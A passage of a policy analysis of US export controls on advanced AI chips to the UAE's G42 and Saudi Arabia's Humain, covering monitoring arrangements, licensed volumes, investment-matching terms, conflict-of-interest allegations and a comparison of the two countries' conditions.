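The most direct way to check how customers use the chips would be to read their data, but customers would hate this, and it may conflict with privacy law and with Gulf rules on keeping data in the country. "Confidential computing" partly addresses the problem. The chip encrypts the customer's data while working on it and gives the operator cryptographic proof that the expected software is running. This protects the data but also prevents the operator from seeing it, and the operator still has to answer for how customers use the machines. Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy that sells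 end-use checks, acknowledges that the problem is "only partially solved".

### What G42 has running

G42 has responded to the American conditions with its Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), a set of security and compliance controls for the data centres that hold its American chips. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the American and Emirati governments. The company lists controls on physical and computer access, screening and authorisation of staff, continuous monitoring and logging, and the segregation of regulated equipment. It says these align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, which is a weaker claim than certification.

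In October 2025, G42 was trying to persuade the Commerce Department to let it have more chips. Semafor reported that month that G42 had built the data centres with hardware only from Western countries and encrypted the computing part to an American federal standard. G42 also physically separates the computing equipment from the cameras and cooling systems. This is sensible because cameras and cooling controllers are often badly protected, and an intruder who got into one could otherwise try to reach the servers.

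G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work in the data centres. The nationality rule is easy to apply, and an inspector can check it against the payroll. But because it is based only on citizenship, it excludes a Chinese engineer with no connection to the Chinese government and does not stop a technician of another nationality who is paid by a Chinese company.

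The telemetry, a stream of measurements from the machines, gives the most direct information about workloads. G42 can use it to watch in real time for unusual changes in computing activity, including changes that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. G42 might not know whose model it was, but it could stop the job and ask.

After a joint working group on export controls met on 26 March 2026, the State Department issued a statement acknowledging G42's progress in building its "already operational" RTE, according to Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The statement is better evidence than G42's word that at least some of the RTE exists, but it is not an audit. Neither government has published test results or a list of the sites that the RTE covers.

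### What G42 has announced

In February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an Assurance Compute Framework, which would add two things to the RTE. The first, a common operating picture, would be a continuously updated view of where the controlled chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The second, cryptographic tracking, would record how much computing each group of chips does, down to the level of "tokens", presumably the fragments of text that models read and write. G42 offered the framework as a blueprint for other members of the American-led Pax Silica group.

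Jacob Helberg of the State Department told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about it the next day. Combs's *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* quotes him as calling the plan a "pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis". Helberg said the common operating picture could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was gaining improper access to G42's clusters in the UAE.

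G42's wording was more cautious. It promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean a live display in Washington or a quarterly meeting. A month after Helberg's testimony, the working group said in a statement in Bloomberg Law that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture as an additional mechanism.

A July 2026 paper by Alvarez & Marsal describes the Assurance Compute Framework as if it were already running and cites two AI models as its results. But G42's partners released one of them, the medical model Med42, in October 2023, before G42 had announced its break with Chinese suppliers, and the other in December 2025. The paper also cites the world ranking of a G42 supercomputer in Buffalo, New York, where the chips needed no export licence. These examples show that G42 can build AI systems, but they are not evidence that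 its monitoring works.

If G42's software produces all the data in the common operating picture, American officials will see only what G42 chooses to send. They could check the data against sources outside G42's control, such as Nvidia's shipping records, the electricity company's meter readings and signed replies from the chips themselves. A mismatch would be a reason to send an inspector.

Cryptographic tracking has a similar weakness. A signature on a usage record can show whether anyone altered the record later, but not whether it was complete when the software wrote it. Counting inside the chip would be more reliable. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but according to Ansari the designers meant the counters for finding faults, and anyone who can change the low-level software can access them. Tamper-resistant counters would take leading chip companies an estimated 18 months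 to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely. If G42 plans to deploy its tracking soon, it will probably have to rely mostly on software.

### The licensed chips at KAUST

The clearest published case of licence conditions in use is at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where BIS licensed the American chips in one part of the Shaheen III supercomputer. That part ranked 22nd in the world in June 2026, and Alvarez & Marsal call it the fastest computer in the Middle East. The consultancy is not neutral, because the Commerce Department approved it as the project's outside security consultant, and the consultants who wrote its paper had helped to design G42's RTE while at another firm. The consultancy discloses both facts and asks readers to weigh its argument accordingly.

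A committee had evaluated research on KAUST's computers since 2009, and the university widened the committee's work to cover the end-use screening, AI model controls and data rules that the export licence required. The consultants favour authorising each project separately instead of giving a user general access. Under such a system, a chemist with permission to simulate battery materials would need separate permission to train a language model.

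The model controls cover the copying of trained models, which counting chips cannot detect because a model is a file that someone can copy out of the building while every chip stays in place. BIS no longer has a general rule on this. Holland & Knight note that the BIS rule of November 2026 removed the control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which was part of the unenforced Diffusion Rule. A condition in an individual licence can still restrict such copying.

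According to the consultants, KAUST met the licence terms without delaying the machine. That is useful evidence about cost and speed, but the computer's high ranking does not rule out misuse. KAUST is also an easier case than G42. A university can ask its researchers what they are working on, and most of them hope to publish it, while a bank that rents servers from G42 will expect privacy. The consultants say that both projects had unusual advantages, including the personal commitment of heads of state and individually negotiated licences. They estimate that a newcomer would need 12 to 36 months to set up a full system and would spend a single-digit percentage of the project's lifetime cost on it. On a $30 billion project, that would be between $300 million and $2.7 billion.

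Alvarez & Marsal want outside consultants to be a regular part of large chip exports, which would bring work to firms like theirs. The idea still has merit, because an outsider can compare the inventory, staff list, customer files and usage logs with each other, which no single check does. The weakness is that a consultant whom the operator picks and pays may lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report. The consultancy's proposals include accreditation and conflict-of-interest rules. Drafters could also require that reports go to BIS and the operator at the same time.

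### Whether G42 must keep monitoring

Before July 2026 G42 had to satisfy American officials to get chips. The Commerce Department approved G42 and Humain in November 2025 on condition that they meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. The department did not publish the requirements. The institute urged it to publish them so that other buyers and their suppliers would know what to build.

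On one reading, G42's listing as an approved entity made the RTE optional, because the July rule sets no security terms for new shipments. Even the terms on older shipments may have lapsed, because section 750.7 of the EAR releases exporters and foreign buyers from a licence's conditions once the same goods can be shipped without one. G42 could then switch off its telemetry without breaking any export rule. Helberg's phrase "on a voluntary basis" fits this reading.

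The other reading is that G42 has to keep its controls because it will need American approval again. Its listing expires on 6 April 2027, and Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* describes BIS as judging all Emirati companies that apply by their "compliance capabilities and track record". A company that had just dismantled its controls would do badly on that test. The State Department's March statement also tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". But the legal support for this reading is weaker than it looks, because in the Federal Register BIS sets out the track-record test for companies that want the wider STA exemption, which G42 does not have. It gives no test for companies that want only chips, although officials could apply the same one.

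The November 2026 rule on remote access has separately made one part of the monitoring compulsory. Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customer checks and tell the buyer to follow BIS's guidance on knowing its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

| What officials want to know | What the published rules require | What G42 decides for itself |
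|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | A licence before G42 passes chips to an unlisted company | Inventories, location checks and who sees the results |
| Who can touch them | No specific security measures | Staff screening, the bar on Chinese nationals, separate hardware |
| Who the customers are | Checks for Chinese ownership or control | How closely to examine everybody else |
| What the chips are doing | No military or other barred uses | Telemetry, usage logs and cryptographic tracking |

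The Chip Security Act would add a requirement about chip location. The text Rehman quotes covers chips exported to any foreign country, with no exemption for listed buyers, but the requirement need not take effect until about the end of 2027.

The optional reading is probably the better account of the law, but the other is a fair prediction of how G42 will behave until April. G42 has already paid for most of the RTE and has good reason to look careful while its approval is under review. It will be tempted to economise later, if BIS renews the approval without an end date. BIS could easily prevent that, because each company's entry on the list already specifies what it may receive. BIS could limit G42's entry to chips that stay inside the RTE and require an outside consultant to report on those chips.

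## Agreeing volumes, investment and timing

An inspector who counts G42's chips needs a total to compare them with, but American officials have published no limit on its purchases since July 2026. Before then, the American and Emirati governments bargained over how many chips the UAE would get, how much Emirati money would go to the United States in return, and how fast each side had to deliver.

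### Reported, licensed and delivered

Press reports in May 2025 described a ceiling of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year for the UAE, with a fifth for G42. Senate Banking Democrats call it a preliminary agreement. TechInformed reports that it runs from 2025 until at least 2027 and perhaps to 2030. The White House fact sheet on the deal, *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), gives no number of chips.

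The licences were much smaller. In October 2025 BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers in the UAE, including Oracle, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025). G42 had to wait until November, when it and Humain each received permission to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300s, then Nvidia's best chip, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

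| Quantity | For whom | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips a year | The whole UAE | Press reports of a preliminary agreement, May 2025 |
| 100,000 chips a year | G42, as its fifth of that total | Press reports, May 2025 |
| Several billion dollars' worth | American companies in the UAE | Licences, by October 2025 |
| 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | G42 | Licence, November 2025 |
| "First batch", size not public | G42 | Delivery confirmed, May 2026 |
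| No published limit | G42, Core42 and the other listed buyers | Rule in force since July 2026 |

G42 had received no chips beyond that first batch when BIS changed the rules in July, according to Just Security. The number delivered since then is also not public.

Politicians often blur these categories. In February 2026 House Oversight Democrats (2026) and other members wrote that Trump had approved the export of 500,000 chips, 100,000 of them for G42. At the time, G42 had a licence for 35,000 chips.

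The volumes are also confusing because some are given in H100 equivalents and others in chips. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 million to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. Supplying 100,000 chips a year for five years would total only 500,000 chips. The two figures agree if each new chip counts as two or three H100s, which is about right for Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

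### Chips and megawatts

G42's licence covers 35 per cent of its reported share for one year. Comparing the licence with the campus requires an assumption about power per chip, and published figures differ. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) puts the capacity of the five-gigawatt campus at 2.5 million processors, which is consistent with the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip. Just Security puts the power needed for 35,000 GB300s at 100 megawatts. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) describes two orders, announced by Humain in October 2026, that can be used to check these figures.

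| Chips | Power | Power per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million, B200 class | 5,000 MW | 2.0 kW |
| 6,000 B300s | 14 MW | 2.3 kW |
| 35,000 GB300s | 100 MW | 2.9 kW |
| 21,000 Vera Rubins (the next generation) | 70 MW | 3.3 kW |

Newer chips draw more power, which explains part of the spread. But the B300 and GB300 contain the same graphics processor, so the gap between their estimates probably comes from what each estimate includes besides the chip, such as cooling and spare capacity.

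At 2.9 kilowatts each, G42's 35,000 chips would use half of the 200-megawatt first phase, 10 per cent of Stargate UAE's capacity and 2 per cent of the whole campus's. At 2.3 kilowatts they would need about 82 megawatts, or 41 per cent of the first phase. Either way, the licence covered a useful first order but only a small fraction of the campus that the presidents had unveiled.

By the same arithmetic, the annual ceiling would probably not have restrained anyone in 2026. At 2.9 kilowatts each, 500,000 GB300s need about 1.4 gigawatts, and the campus was due to have 0.2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Even G42's 100,000 would have needed more power than the first phase could supply. The ceiling would start to matter only once the UAE had built several times as much capacity.

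A limit counted in chips also permits more computing each year, without anyone renegotiating it, because newer chips are more powerful. Five years at 500,000 chips a year comes to 2.5 million, exactly what the campus would hold at 2 kilowatts a chip. If the UAE filled the campus with Vera Rubins instead, it would need only 1.5 million, and each would do more computing than a B200.

The Commerce Department avoided this in G42's licence by naming the GB300 as the yardstick. Its public terms for Qatar are less precise. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) promises up to 300,000 "advanced chips" through 2028 but does not define the term. Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and the rest are for data centres that American companies operate. The unpublished terms may define an advanced chip, possibly by total processing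 performance, which the Diffusion Rule used for its country caps.

Qatar's deal does have a public ceiling and split, with a third for the national company rather than a fifth. Commentators have compared its 300,000 chips with the 35,000 approved for the UAE, for example in Hindustan Times' *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). The comparison makes the UAE look worse off than it is, because its listed buyers no longer need those approvals. The same article describes American companies as "owning" the Qatari data centres, but the department wrote "operated", which is a different condition.

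### What the UAE has to match

In its May 2025 fact sheet, the White House said that the UAE had committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. Bloomberg later described the rule differently, saying that the UAE matches the value of the chips it receives dollar for dollar (*US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy*, carried by The Star, 2025).

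These rules would require different amounts of investment. Matching the capacity of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, which costs about $30 billion, would mean supporting a gigawatt in the United States, probably for a similar sum. Under the dollar rule, the UAE would have to invest only the price of the chips, and the reported wording does not confine that money to data centres.

The phrase "invest in" is also vague. Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that MGX planned to invest about $7 billion in the American Stargate project. OpenAI and its partners put the project's headline cost at $500 billion. If the whole project counts as a match, MGX could satisfy the rule for all five gigawatts with a 1.4 per cent stake. If only MGX's own share counts, its $7 billion would pay for about a quarter of a gigawatt at Abu Dhabi prices.

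G42's subsidiary Core42 is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased 20 megawatts in Minneapolis (EnterpriseAM, *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls*, 2026). The two sites would total 80 megawatts, against the 200 due in Abu Dhabi, so other Emirati investors would have to supply the rest. MGX also co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic will surely spend much of that on computing, but it is unclear whether a stake in a company that rents data centres would count.

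The UAE made a larger promise in March 2025, when it pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Matching the entire Abu Dhabi campus at $30 billion a gigawatt would take $150 billion, roughly a ninth of the pledge, so most of the money would have to go elsewhere. The fact sheet lists other sectors, such as energy and manufacturing, and deals that include a $14.5 billion aircraft order and a $60 billion oil and gas partnership with Adnoc. The aircraft order is a purchase rather than an investment, and much of the oil spending will presumably take place in the Gulf.

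The official figures for money already invested are no clearer. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. BIS valued it at "over $1 trillion" in the Federal Register of July 2026. Direct investment cannot plausibly have grown thirtyfold in three years, so BIS was probably counting pledges, shareholdings or both.

Lutnick and his Emirati counterpart, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, met in June 2026 to review the first year of investments, according to the UAE Embassy's *One Year After State Visit, Record Trade and Investment Flows Marked* (2026). There seems to be no public list of the American data centres that count as matches, and without one outsiders could not tell whether the UAE was falling behind. Such a list would need only each site's address, its capacity in megawatts and the share that Emirati investors financed.

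### Releasing chips in stages

American officials enforced the investment condition, at least for a while. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang frustrated by UAE AI chip delay, claims report*, Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments before the chips moved, and the wait frustrated Huang and several administration officials. The United States issued the October 2025 licences only after the UAE had made what an American official called concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount.

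A good reason to deliver chips in stages is that American officials can withhold only those that have not yet shipped. If the UAE were due 2.5 million chips at 500,000 a year and a serious breach came to light after the second year, the United States could still withhold 1.5 million. Hussain proposes conditioning each year's imports on regulatory cooperation, with location tracking and reports from the UAE on the chips already delivered. Small batches also suit a buyer that is building its data centers in phases, since chips lose value in storage.

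The argument against is that licensing delays undermine the UAE's attraction, which is speed. Just Security cites a model in which a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months to connect before the war, against two years in the United States. That two-month advantage disappears if a finished building waits half a year for a licence. According to the Arab Gulf States Institute's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, the deals announced in May had stalled by autumn 2025. Just Security adds that Emirati leaders were increasingly frustrated, and that MGX has put more money into a data centre project near Paris anchored by the French AI company Mistral. That may be ordinary diversification, but it shows that Emirati investors can invest elsewhere.

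Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of delay. A buyer can plan around a delay if it knows what will end it. Officials could have told G42 in May 2025 that a first batch would arrive once a site passed inspection, and a second after six months without a violation. Instead, G42 waited while officials argued over its investments and its links to China, and they learned little in that time about how it handles chips.

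The first licences look sensibly staged, with American companies receiving theirs before G42 received one for a small order. But BIS removed the limit within about two months of confirmation that the first batch had arrived, and no assessment of how G42 handled that batch is public. The next stage is now the expiry of G42's approval on 6 April 2027.

### A reward for fighting Iran

BIS justified the July upgrade partly by the UAE's support in the war against Iran. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS added that the country was a Major Defense Partner and had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

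The UAE had carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Emirati officials had lobbied against the war, but after it began they asked the White House directly for better export status, citing India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016.

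Rewarding an ally this way has precedent, since American export rules have always grouped countries partly by alliance. But a reward for past help cannot work as a condition. If G42 mishandled its chips next year, BIS could not claim that the UAE had broken its side of the exchange, because the air strikes would already have happened. Just Security finds no new Emirati security commitments in return for the upgrade and no visible concessions on China or Russia. The UAE could answer that it risked Iranian retaliation, as few other US partners did.

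### The World Liberty stake

Critics suspect that the UAE also paid for chip access privately, by investing in a Trump family company. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial. Trump and his sons had launched this cryptocurrency company four months earlier with Steve Witkoff, now Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel took two of World Liberty's five board seats.

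According to the House Democrats' letter, about $187 million of the first $250 million went to Trump family companies and $31 million to companies linked to Witkoff. Trump's financial disclosure later listed $263 million from the sale, which is consistent with the letter. If the second instalment was divided like the first, the family's companies received about $374 million in all. Trump personally owns 70 per cent of one of those companies, according to the letter, and 70 per cent of $374 million is $262 million.

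A second transaction involved MGX's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty announced in May 2025 that MGX would pay for it with World Liberty's dollar-backed token. The issuer of such a token can earn interest on the dollars behind it. Senate Banking Democrats quote a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 per cent return would generate $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family.

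The senators list ten policy actions since the stake was sold that they believe benefited the UAE, and say these "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. The chip agreement of May 2025 and G42's licence in November belong on the list, but others fit less well. The decision to drop the Diffusion Rule also helped many other countries, and G42's announcement of its own monitoring framework was not an action by the American government. G42 has called the report's allegation about Chinese missiles "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio.

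The chip volumes before 2026 are weak evidence of favouritism. G42 and Humain each received 35,000 chips on the same day, and Lutnick had kept the UAE waiting for months after Sheikh Tahnoon bought the stake. The UAE had also sought chips, and obtained some licences, under Biden. The July upgrade is harder to explain without favouritism because Saudi Arabia received nothing similar, though the war is another possible explanation.

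The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with Trump's family or World Liberty's executives, and called the upgrade "one of the most significant achievements of the administration". His denial covers only his own conversations, not what happened at the White House, where Emirati officials had lobbied.

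The House Democrats had already asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate. Their letter has eight questions, including whether the stake influenced the licences, whether the White House or the Commerce Department made the decision, and whether career staff objected. Investigators could answer most of these from documents. Officials record who reviews a licence application, and a file showing that political appointees had overruled their experts would be significant, though not proof of a bargain. The July rule will make later decisions harder to trace, because sales to listed buyers involve no licence applications.

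Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove had described the letter as a precursor to an investigation she would open as a subcommittee chair (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, 2026). Democratic-led committees will be able to issue subpoenas instead of requests. The committees will have about three months before G42's approval expires, so BIS may have to decide on renewal while its officials are testifying about the original decision.

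Congress would find it much harder to reverse the deal because Trump can veto a bill. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM before the election that he found it hard to imagine a "full 180-degree reversal", because American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other. Still, people in Washington could see a renewal as a scandal even if Abu Dhabi considers it routine, which gives BIS a reason to attach published conditions to it.

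### Chips that American buyers also want

Chris McGuire, who led chip export policy in the Biden White House, objects to the volumes. Il Foglio quotes his view that the July rule "exacerbates the already severe chip shortage and slows down US AI development". TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has warned that the shortage has no immediate solution. Trump has sounded sympathetic to this argument. He had said that top Nvidia chips would not leave the United States, but in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it would ship them to the UAE, according to Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025).

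SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, replied in May 2025 in *AI Arrives in the Middle East* that American data centres were running into the limits of the power grid, while the Gulf had energy to spare and would also finance construction in the United States. On this argument, if an American company has a chip but no electricity for it, sending the chip to Abu Dhabi does not slow American AI development.

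The answer depends on which shortage is worse, which varies by company and has probably changed since SemiAnalysis wrote. The number of American buyers with finished, powered buildings who are waiting for chips would be useful evidence. BIS says in the Federal Register that the UAE will get its chips "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", but gives no figures to support this and sets no limit that would ensure it.

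Under the reported split, the objection also applies most clearly to the fifth of the chips that would go to G42 instead of an American buyer. American companies would receive the rest, so the sales would mostly move American-owned computing abroad. Investment matching does not help with a chip shortage, because a gigawatt that the UAE finances in Texas needs as many chips as a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. The rule therefore doubles the demand for chips while it eases the demand for capital.

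In October 2025, the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other arms-embargoed countries. Nvidia opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill that December. It would probably have had little effect on sales to Abu Dhabi, because the UAE is not under an arms embargo.

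## Extending the terms to Saudi Arabia and other partners

On 19 November 2025, G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain received identical licences for up to 35,000 GB300-class chips each. Less than eight months later, BIS let G42 buy without a licence but still required one for Humain. American officials have treated Saudi Arabia more cautiously than the UAE since then.

### Humain and the Saudi agreement

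The Public Investment Fund set up Humain in May 2025, just before Trump visited Riyadh. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, previously ran the technology arm of Aramco, the state oil company. Aramco plans to become a "significant" minority shareholder and to contribute its AI staff and assets, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025).

Humain wants more than 6 gigawatts of data centres by 2034. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) gives its 2030 target as 1.9 gigawatts, while The National gives about 3. The whole kingdom had 467 megawatts in early 2026. Amin told Martin (2026), in *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, that a data centre costs $11 million to $12 million a megawatt, which would put 3 gigawatts at roughly $35 billion. His figure is far lower per gigawatt than the $30 billion for a single gigawatt in Abu Dhabi, presumably because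 it leaves out the chips.

On the day of the chip approvals, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) lists its subjects as chip supply, applications, infrastructure and investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the crown prince's visit apparently describes the same agreement. It refers to a memorandum that gives the kingdom American AI systems while protecting US technology from "foreign influence", but does not explain how the technology would be protected. People familiar with the Saudi and Emirati agreements told Bloomberg that both include terms against diversion to adversary countries, but would not describe the security conditions on the chips (NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s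 G42, Saudis’ Humain*).

Humain had announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, and the licence covered about 6 per cent of that number. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that the company expected to need 400,000 chips over four years. Humain received its first shipment in December 2025, and Just Security reports that some Saudi government services have used the new hardware.

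### Who owns and runs the Saudi sites

Amin told Martin that Humain has two businesses. It constructs buildings to order for hyperscalers, "and they purchase the GPUs", and it sells access to AI models through its own cloud. In the first business, the American customer owns the chips and a Saudi company owns the building. Stargate UAE seems to partly reverse this arrangement, with American companies running chips that belong to G42.

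| Project | Size | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain Cloud | 14 MW of Nvidia B300s from late 2026, plus AMD and Qualcomm chips | Probably Humain | Humain | Partly running |
| AWS AI Zone, Riyadh | Up to 150,000 Nvidia chips | Not public | AWS | Planned |
| xAI site | More than 500 MW | Not public | Not public | Planned |
| Joint venture with AMD and Cisco | 100 MW at first, up to 1 GW by 2030 | Not public | Not public | Planned |
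| Capacity for an unnamed American client | 50 MW of Nvidia Vera Rubins | Not public | Not public | Due June 2027, not final |

The AWS and xAI figures come from Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*, and the joint venture figures come from a report carried by LexisNexis. Humain's own cloud is the best documented of the projects. By September 2026 it was serving government and business customers on Nvidia chips, and a separate AMD cluster with Cisco networking was live, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Adobe is moving some of its AI work onto Humain's Qualcomm chips.

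Only the AWS zone clearly fits Lutnick's promise of American-managed cloud services throughout the region. At Humain Cloud, a Saudi company holds the administrator accounts, and American companies are suppliers or customers. The xAI site may or may not fit the promise.

The deal that Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026 divides capacity more evenly than the UAE arrangement, in which American companies reportedly get four-fifths. Of its 84 megawatts, 50 are for the American client and 34 for Humain Cloud. Humain will probably need further permission to complete its own part, or the client will have to get separate permission. If BIS counted each Vera Rubin chip as two GB300s, for example, the planned 21,000 would exceed the entire November 2025 licence.

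American companies also need licences to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, which is still in country group D:4. Amazon has to apply before it sends them to Riyadh, but it can send the same chips to its own data centres in Abu Dhabi without a licence. This gives hyperscalers a reason to expand in the UAE first, regardless of what Humain charges for electricity.

### Humain's promise and Huawei's cloud

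In October 2025 Amin was still waiting for the chip licence. He said Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including that it would not buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025).

Humain can keep this promise more easily than G42 could, because it was a new company with no Huawei servers to replace. But the promise covers only purchases from one Chinese manufacturer. If Aramco transferred a data centre to Humain as part of its contribution, the promise would not cover any Huawei equipment inside, because Humain would not have bought it. Barring Huawei equipment from any site that Humain owns or operates would close that gap.

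The promise also doesn't cover Chinese models. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that Humain had built an AI platform on M3, an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Amin wants Humain to be "a Switzerland for open models", and argues that open models give the kingdom an answer to any geopolitical scenario. Running M3 on American chips probably breaks none of the published conditions, but it defeats part of the purpose of selling the whole AI stack, because Saudi developers would learn to build on a Chinese model.

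Huawei Cloud still operates in Saudi Arabia, so a ministry can buy computing from Humain for one project and from Huawei for the next. No public Saudi commitment prevents this, and the American licence gives BIS influence only over Humain.

### The two countries, condition by condition

| Condition | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Country group A:5; G42 and Core42 buy chips without a licence until 6 April 2027 | Country group D:4; buyers need licences |
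| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate; G42 may run its own chips | AWS at its AI Zone; Humain runs its own cloud |
| Chinese suppliers | G42 says it has removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments | Humain says it will not buy from Huawei; Huawei Cloud operates in the kingdom |
| Monitoring | G42's Regulated Technology Environment, which the July rule does not require | Unpublished security and reporting terms in Humain's licence |
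| Investment | $1.4 trillion pledged over ten years, with a promise to match data centres | Almost $1 trillion pledged; no published matching rule |
| Defence relationship | Major Defense Partner; took part in the war against Iran | Major non-NATO ally; Strategic Defense Agreement |

The UAE's terms are better for buyers. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that a licence like the Saudi one "may be ephemeral", because officials can revoke it for a particular product or user. The Saudi terms are stronger for American officials in one important way, because Humain's security requirements are conditions of a licence it still depends on, whereas G42's may have lapsed when BIS stopped requiring licences for the company's chips. If both companies let a reseller supply a Chinese customer, BIS would have a clearer case against Humain.

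The Saudi investment pledge is close to the Emirati one in size, but no published rule ties it to chips. Middle East AI News, in *US–Saudi Strategic AI Partnership signed*, interprets the partnership as following the White House's policy of pairing chip exports with investment. Saudi investment already comes with its own conditions. Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Californian video company, which then agreed to begin using Saudi data centres. Amin has said that Humain's planned venture fund, of $10 billion or more, will invest only in companies that use Saudi data centres for some of their work or employ people in the kingdom. Some of the money counted as investment in the United States may therefore pay for computing in Saudi Arabia.

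### Why the UAE got more

Defence is the explanation closest to BIS's own, since BIS cited the UAE's help in the war when it changed the rules. Park points out that only the UAE and India are Major Defense Partners. But Saudi Arabia also has close defence ties with the United States. Trump named it a major non-NATO ally in November 2025, as Bloomberg's *Trump Calls Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally in Boost to MBS* (2025) reported, and approved a sale package that included future deliveries of F-35 fighter jets. Israel is a harder case for this explanation because it fought Iran alongside the United States, yet Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's export status.

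Compliance may have helped the UAE. Park says it is unclear whether Humain has anything like the arrangement with BIS's export control officer in the UAE, so the Emirati system "may seem more legible to Washington". G42 also announced its plan for a shared view of its chips in February 2026, after it and Humain had received equal licences. But BIS did not make that plan a condition of the July rule, as it probably would have if monitoring had been the deciding factor. Saudi institutions can also satisfy American officials, as the KAUST supercomputer shows.

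Park's third suggestion is timing, which she says to take "with a grain of salt". The UAE agreed its framework in May 2025, six months before the Saudis, and BIS published a rule 14 months later. At the same pace, a Saudi rule would appear in January 2027. If it does, timing largely explains the gap. If nothing has appeared by mid-2027, this explanation will look weak.

Ties to China do not clearly distinguish Saudi Arabia from the UAE. Members of Congress have worried about both countries' ties, and Park found no formal American statement favouring either country on those grounds. Critics would also point to the Emirati stake in World Liberty, but that does not explain why the two companies' licences were identical in November 2025.

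The UAE had also offered to make its AI company mostly American-owned, which Saudi Arabia had not. Mohammed Soliman, a director at the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain is now seeking outside investors partly to prepare for "a G42-style arrangement with Washington". A simpler motive is that the Public Investment Fund wants its companies to draw less on state money. Amin aims to raise 70 per cent of Humain's finance from third parties and hopes to list the company in Riyadh and New York by 2029. A New York listing would give American officials audited accounts to read, but it would not make Humain an American company by any of the stricter tests that BIS might apply to G42.

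### Qatar's written limits

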